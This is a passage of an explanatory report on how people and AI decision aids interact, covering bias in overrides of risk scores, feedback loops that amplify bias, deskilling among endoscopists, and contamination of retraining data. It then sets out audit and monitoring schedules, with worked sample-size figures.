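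Judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants got lenient bail, even when their risk scores were identical.

This doesn't prove that any particular judge was harsher on Black defendants. In the opening example, suppose one reviewer overturns 5% of release recommendations and another overturns 25%, whichever group the defendant belongs to. If the lenient reviewer handles 75% of the recommendations in one group and 25% in the other, the overall rates are:

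0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%

These are the same rates as before, although neither reviewer treats the groups differently. The gap still affects the defendants, but training reviewers to avoid prejudice wouldn't close it. The court would need to assign cases differently or get its reviewers to agree on a standard.

Some differences between groups may be deliberate. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

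The working-paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. This is unequal treatment by age, but many people would defend it because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Auditors can use a gap in overrides to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge whether the reason for the gap is acceptable.

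### When people and the model learn from each other

People can also pick up a bias from a model that learned it from other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

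The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. They then asked another 50 people to judge arrays, showing them the classifier's answer to each one only after they had given their own, so that they couldn't just copy it. Their initial judgments were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training labels were unreliable as well as slightly biased. Suppose 53% of labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which ones. The classifier would then do better by always answering "sad", which would match 53% of the labels. Answering "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only about 50%.

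Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two more sets of labels, both 53% "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, its output was "more sad" every time. An organisation that trains a model on its reviewers' past decisions should therefore worry about inconsistent decisions as well as prejudiced ones.

The bias did not grow when people saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, "more sad" answers rose to only 55% in the last block. People may have learned more from the classifier when they knew it was an AI because they expected an AI to be better at the task.

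The experiment tested only one pass through the feedback loop described in the paper's title. A bias passed from people to a classifier and then to new people, but nobody retrained the classifier on the new people's answers. We don't know whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade as people got more practice. The first group's own bias fell from 57% "more sad" answers in their first block to 52% after that.

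Another of their experiments used Stable Diffusion, an AI that makes images from text. When asked for a photo of a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. The researchers showed 100 people sets of six faces, with men and women from three racial groups, and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. People chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the AI's images and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed, from 28% to 27%.

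People can also learn good habits from an AI. In a task where people judged the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. The two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking reviewers whether a biased model has affected them is therefore unlikely to show whether it has.

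### A skewed model and a person's own mistake

A model's bias can also combine with an error that people make anyway, such as *base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people, mostly without medical expertise, to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were the most common of the three and that dengue was very rare in Europe.

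Each person worked with two AIs. The researchers trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. They chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

Advice from the balanced AI multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, while advice from the skewed AI multiplied them by about 1.58. With the skewed AI, people also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even in their initial judgments. With the balanced AI, they chose it less often. The skewed AI therefore seems to have strengthened people's neglect of base rates, and the balanced AI seems to have reduced it.

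On average, people dropped a wrong judgment for the skewed AI's right advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed that the skewed AI kept giving the same answer and stopped trusting it. But people still gave up right judgments for its wrong advice about 25% of the time, so their distrust did not make them good at spotting its mistakes.

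The drift over time is a tentative finding, since the researchers decided to look for it after registering their plan. The two AIs also advised on different sets of patients, and the skewed AI's set had more dengue cases. This can't easily explain why people changed their answers after seeing the advice, because the patient was the same before and after. But it could explain some of the difference between the AIs in how often people followed correct advice.

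The experiment was about diseases, but the same thing could happen with social groups. The researchers give the example of a model trained on data in which heart disease is underdiagnosed in women. A doctor who already underestimates how common the disease is in women might become more likely to miss it after using such a model.

### When people narrow the gap

People can also make a model's decisions more equal. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions by child-abuse hotline workers who used a risk score. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the algorithm had decided alone.

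In interviews, the workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that call workers with access to the original records resisted many faulty scores.

A narrower gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer, because it could result from workers dismissing reports about Black children who really were in danger and who then came to harm. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know what happened to the children whose cases the workers closed.

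The 20-point gap was also hypothetical, because the algorithm never decided alone. The size of the gap depends on the score at which the algorithm would have ordered an investigation. Still, someone who audited only the model would have predicted a much larger gap than families faced. In the opening example, someone who audited only the court's model would have missed a gap altogether. An audit therefore has to cover the final decisions as well as the model.

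### What data an audit needs

The overall rates for each group are not enough. In the opening example, suppose reviewers also release some people whom the AI wanted to detain, 10% of them in the first group and a third in the second. The release rates are now:

63% + 0.10 × 30% = 66%

56% + 0.33 × 30% = 66%

The gap has disappeared, but the reviewers changed 10 decisions per 100 defendants in the first group and 24 per 100 in the second. They may have good reasons, or they may be judging the second group much more erratically. An auditor will see this difference only by counting overrides of release recommendations separately from overrides of detention recommendations.

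Different questions need different records:

| Question | Records needed | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Are people passing on the model's bias? | A reference standard, and some decisions made without the AI | Errors by the AI, the pair and people alone |
| Do people follow advice selectively? | Initial judgments as well as advice and final decisions | How often people adopt the same kind of advice when they started out disagreeing with it |
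| Do overrides differ by group? | The score and recommendation on the screen, the final decision, the reviewer and the reason | Override rates at the same score, for each reviewer |
| Are people and the model learning each other's bias? | Dated initial judgments, model versions, and a list of the decisions used for retraining | Changes from one period to the next |

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. Organisations sometimes avoid recording this in the hope of being fair, but then they can't check whether they are. Where the law on sensitive data allows it, they could keep the information in a separate file that neither the model nor the reviewers can see.

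To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between final release rates of 63% and 56%, an auditor needs about 770 cases in each group. Comparing override rates directly can reveal a problem much sooner, because detecting the difference between 10% and 20% takes only about 200 release recommendations, or roughly 285 cases, in each group. Both figures assume independent decisions, so an audit of just a few reviewers would need more cases.

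If the override rates differ, the auditor has to find out whether the overrides were justified. As with the bank's rejected loan applicants, nobody can see whether the people a court detained would have come back for trial. A partial solution is to give a random sample of cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the defendant's group, the AI's recommendation or the first decision. The sample should include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the AI, since people may pass on its bias by agreeing too readily.

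To check for inherited bias, an organisation also needs to see how people decide without the AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" tests to track people's unaided performance. They were concerned with loss of skill rather than bias, and have tried their measures only in a simulation. But an organisation could score the same tests separately for each group to see whether its staff had begun to make the model's mistakes on their own. It would help to run the first test before anyone starts using the AI, because otherwise nobody can tell which biases people already had.

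## Protecting skill and data over months of use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an afternoon or a few weeks. That is long enough to see whether people accept wrong advice, but some problems take months to develop. People may lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call *deskilling*, and trainees may never acquire those skills. If a hospital retrains its AI on its doctors' final decisions, the AI will learn partly from its own advice. The joint score of the person and the AI can stay high throughout, because the AI makes up for what the person can no longer do.

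### Endoscopists on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, but used it only on some dates.

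In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the researchers only observed routine care, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the data did not include how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

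The colonoscopies done with AI also give some reason for doubt. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, more than the 22.4% without AI but less than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Perhaps the endoscopists had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or perhaps the extra workload or a change in the patients lowered detection both with and without AI.

Margondai and colleagues list another objection, that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This objection is weak because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure. The study was too small to be sure of the fall. More reassuringly, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

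### What longer studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
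|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But for the experienced endoscopists, the data were compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced endoscopists also had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

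Both results could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the problem may be less a loss of skill than a lapse of attention, in which endoscopists wait for the software to mark something instead of searching for themselves. A reminder that the software is off might then be enough, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore.

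A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, had a better outcome. It followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 at one hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved over the three years, even in the rooms without AI. The weaker ones did not change significantly in those rooms.

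The AI may have taught the better endoscopists something, but three years of practice could also explain the improvement, since every endoscopist used AI some of the time and there was no group without it for comparison. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that the research team included developers of the software and that none of the endoscopists were beginners.

Their findings are also disputed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that endoscopists found only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that these cancers were so large that endoscopists would hardly need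 AI to see them. The two groups of patients therefore probably differed in some way that the matching missed. (If each group had 2,356 patients, 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%.) Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that counts only adenomas could miss a change in how well its doctors find cancer.

### Skills that never form

*AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had, from *upskilling inhibition*, in which someone never acquires the skill because the AI takes over the difficult cases they would have learned from. A before-and-after test can reveal deskilling, but trainees who have always used AI have no earlier baseline, so a hospital has to compare them with others who learned without it.

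There is little direct evidence on either problem. Of the 22 publications in Natali and colleagues' systematic review, six were interview studies about people's views, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers, an essay and opinion pieces. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) still relied on the Polish study alone for evidence of lost unaided skill, and classed it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

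Outside medicine, a few randomised experiments have tested how using AI affects learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes one by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. But a quiz after one task is weak evidence of what engineers would know after a year of working this way.

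The design of the AI seems to affect whether using it harms people's skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted help improved their practice results, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had practised without AI. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

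Practice with AI doesn't necessarily make people better at working without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items with AI help over several weeks. They did better with its help but got worse at spotting fake items on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that the study had no group that went without AI for the same period, so something else may have caused the decline.

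### How final decisions contaminate the training data

The AI's training data can deteriorate even if the doctors' skills don't. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 680 cases and disagree on 320.

1. The advice shifts the decisions. The doctor gives way in half of the disagreements, whichever of the two is right. The final decisions now match the AI's answer in 840 cases, but they are still right in only 800.
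2. The hospital stores the final decisions as the truth. Of the AI's 200 mistakes, 120 now count as right answers: 40 that the doctor also made and 80 where the doctor gave way.
3. The developer retrains the AI on the stored decisions, and the new version reproduces them on similar cases. It therefore shares more of the doctor's mistakes, and they disagree on only 160 of the next 1,000 cases.
4. The doctor gives way in half of those disagreements too. The new version matches 920 of the stored decisions, so its measured accuracy is 92%.

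| | Measured accuracy of the AI | True accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI, doctor doesn't see its advice | 68% | 80% |
| Original AI, doctor sees its advice | 84% | 80% |
| Retrained once | 92% | 80% |
| Retrained twice | 96% | 80% |

The final decisions are also right 80% of the time in every row, so they have not improved. A real AI would not reproduce the stored decisions perfectly, so its score would rise more slowly. Some hospitals could also correct the record using surgery or laboratory results. But those corrections are least likely when the doctor and the AI both miss something, because the scan is recorded as normal and nobody looks at it again unless the patient returns with symptoms. Retraining can also amplify small biases, as described in the previous section.

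### Safeguards and what they cost

The most obvious way to protect a skill is to practise it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. They don't think all loss of skill is bad. If software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists can give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. But endoscopists must keep enough skill to cope when the AI is missing or wrong.

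Patients can be worse off when clinicians work without AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a trial of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of about 5 percentage points between the two changes. If AI helped as much elsewhere, doing 1,000 colonoscopies without it would mean finding adenomas in about 50 fewer patients. That is a real disadvantage, although most adenomas never become cancer and the trial found no significant difference in cancers detected.

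With scans, a doctor can record an initial judgment and then see the AI's answer, so no patient goes without the AI's help. But Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Rereading old scans with known outcomes avoids this effect and also deprives no patient of the AI's help. It takes only staff time, though it can't test skills that need a live patient.

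To protect the data, a hospital needs a set of cases labeled without any influence from the AI. Records from before the launch are valuable because nobody can recreate them later. Patients and scanners change, however, so the hospital should add a random sample of new cases each year. People who can't see the AI's answers should label these, and nobody should use them for training. If three readers each label the same 500 scans at three minutes per scan, the work takes 75 hours in total. Some of the readers should come from places that don't use the AI, since its regular users may have learned to repeat its mistakes.

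All other stored decisions should include a note of whether the person had seen the AI's advice and which version gave it. The developer can then leave out labels influenced by the advice or give them less weight, though this makes the training set smaller.

*Frictional design* means deliberately making an AI take more effort to use, so that people keep doing some of the thinking. A trainee might have to mark the suspicious area before the software does, or get a hint before the full answer. This takes time and can make people reject good advice, as the forcing designs for meal choices seemed to do. It therefore makes more sense for trainees, or for a random share of cases, than for every decision by a busy specialist. Nobody has shown that it prevents deskilling in doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution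 against deskilling right now."

A hospital also needs a plan for when the AI fails. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A drill in which a department works for half a day without AI can reveal such gaps, but the department will get less work done. Staffing may be a bigger problem than skill. A screening programme that cut its reading by 44%, as the Swedish one did, would need about 80% more readings during an outage, and it may no longer employ enough radiologists to do them.

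### A monitoring schedule

Small declines take many cases to detect. The table shows how many unaided cases a hospital needs before it introduces the AI, and again afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline.

| Unaided rate before | Unaided rate after | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 1,251 |
| 30% | 20% | 294 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 |
| 90% | 85% | 686 |

The first two rows suit a detection rate like the endoscopists', and the others a test scored for accuracy. As with the bias audits, a department with only a few doctors needs more cases. A hospital with many thousands of earlier records can treat its old rate as known, so it needs about 640 new cases for the first row.

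Researchers can easily plan too small a study. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The usual formula requires 1,376, twice as many. With 688, the chance would have been only about 50%.

For a large endoscopy department that finds adenomas in 30% of patients, a workable schedule might look like this:

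| When | What to check | Cases | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Unaided detection | 1,250 | Nothing yet, as this sets the baseline |
| Every month | Workload, mix of patients, inspection time, agreement with the AI | All | Agreement rises by 5 points with the same AI and similar patients |
| Every quarter | Unaided detection | About 310 | 6 points or more below the baseline |
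| Every year | Unaided detection over all four quarters | About 1,250 | 3.5 points or more below the baseline |
| Before each retrained version | Old and new AI on the protected labels | 500 | The new AI matches final decisions better but is no more accurate on these labels |
| Twice a year | Outage drill | Half a day | Staff can't do an essential task, or the backlog lasts into the next day |

The yearly trigger is 3.5 points instead of 5 because, if detection had truly fallen by 5 points, chance would make the measured fall smaller than 5 about half the time. The quarterly check will usually catch only falls of about 8 points or more, but it catches them sooner. The department should also count advanced adenomas and cancers, although these are too rare for a firm trigger.

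On the US figures, doing 1,250 unaided colonoscopies a year would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients. A department might decide this is too many and do fewer unaided cases or pool its results with other hospitals, but it would then take longer to notice a decline.

The department should choose the unaided cases at random, for example by date. If doctors choose, they will probably keep the AI for difficult patients, and their unaided performance will look better than it is. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns of a related problem, that harder cases tend to get more support, so poor results after heavy use of AI don't show that the AI caused them.

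A trigger should start an investigation, because it doesn't show what went wrong. In Poland, reviewers would have had to check whether the surge in patients explained the fall in detection before blaming the AI. They could have compared doctors with similar workloads, or checked whether detection had also fallen at centres without AI.

These numbers are also far too small to judge one doctor by. Someone who finds adenomas in 9 of 30 unaided colonoscopies could have a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Doctors may also resist the checks if they fear being ranked. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology, let clinicians, but not management, see the logs and kept the data separate from performance metrics. A hospital could similarly give each doctor their own results and send managers only the department's total, as long as it has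 another way to deal with a doctor who has become unsafe.
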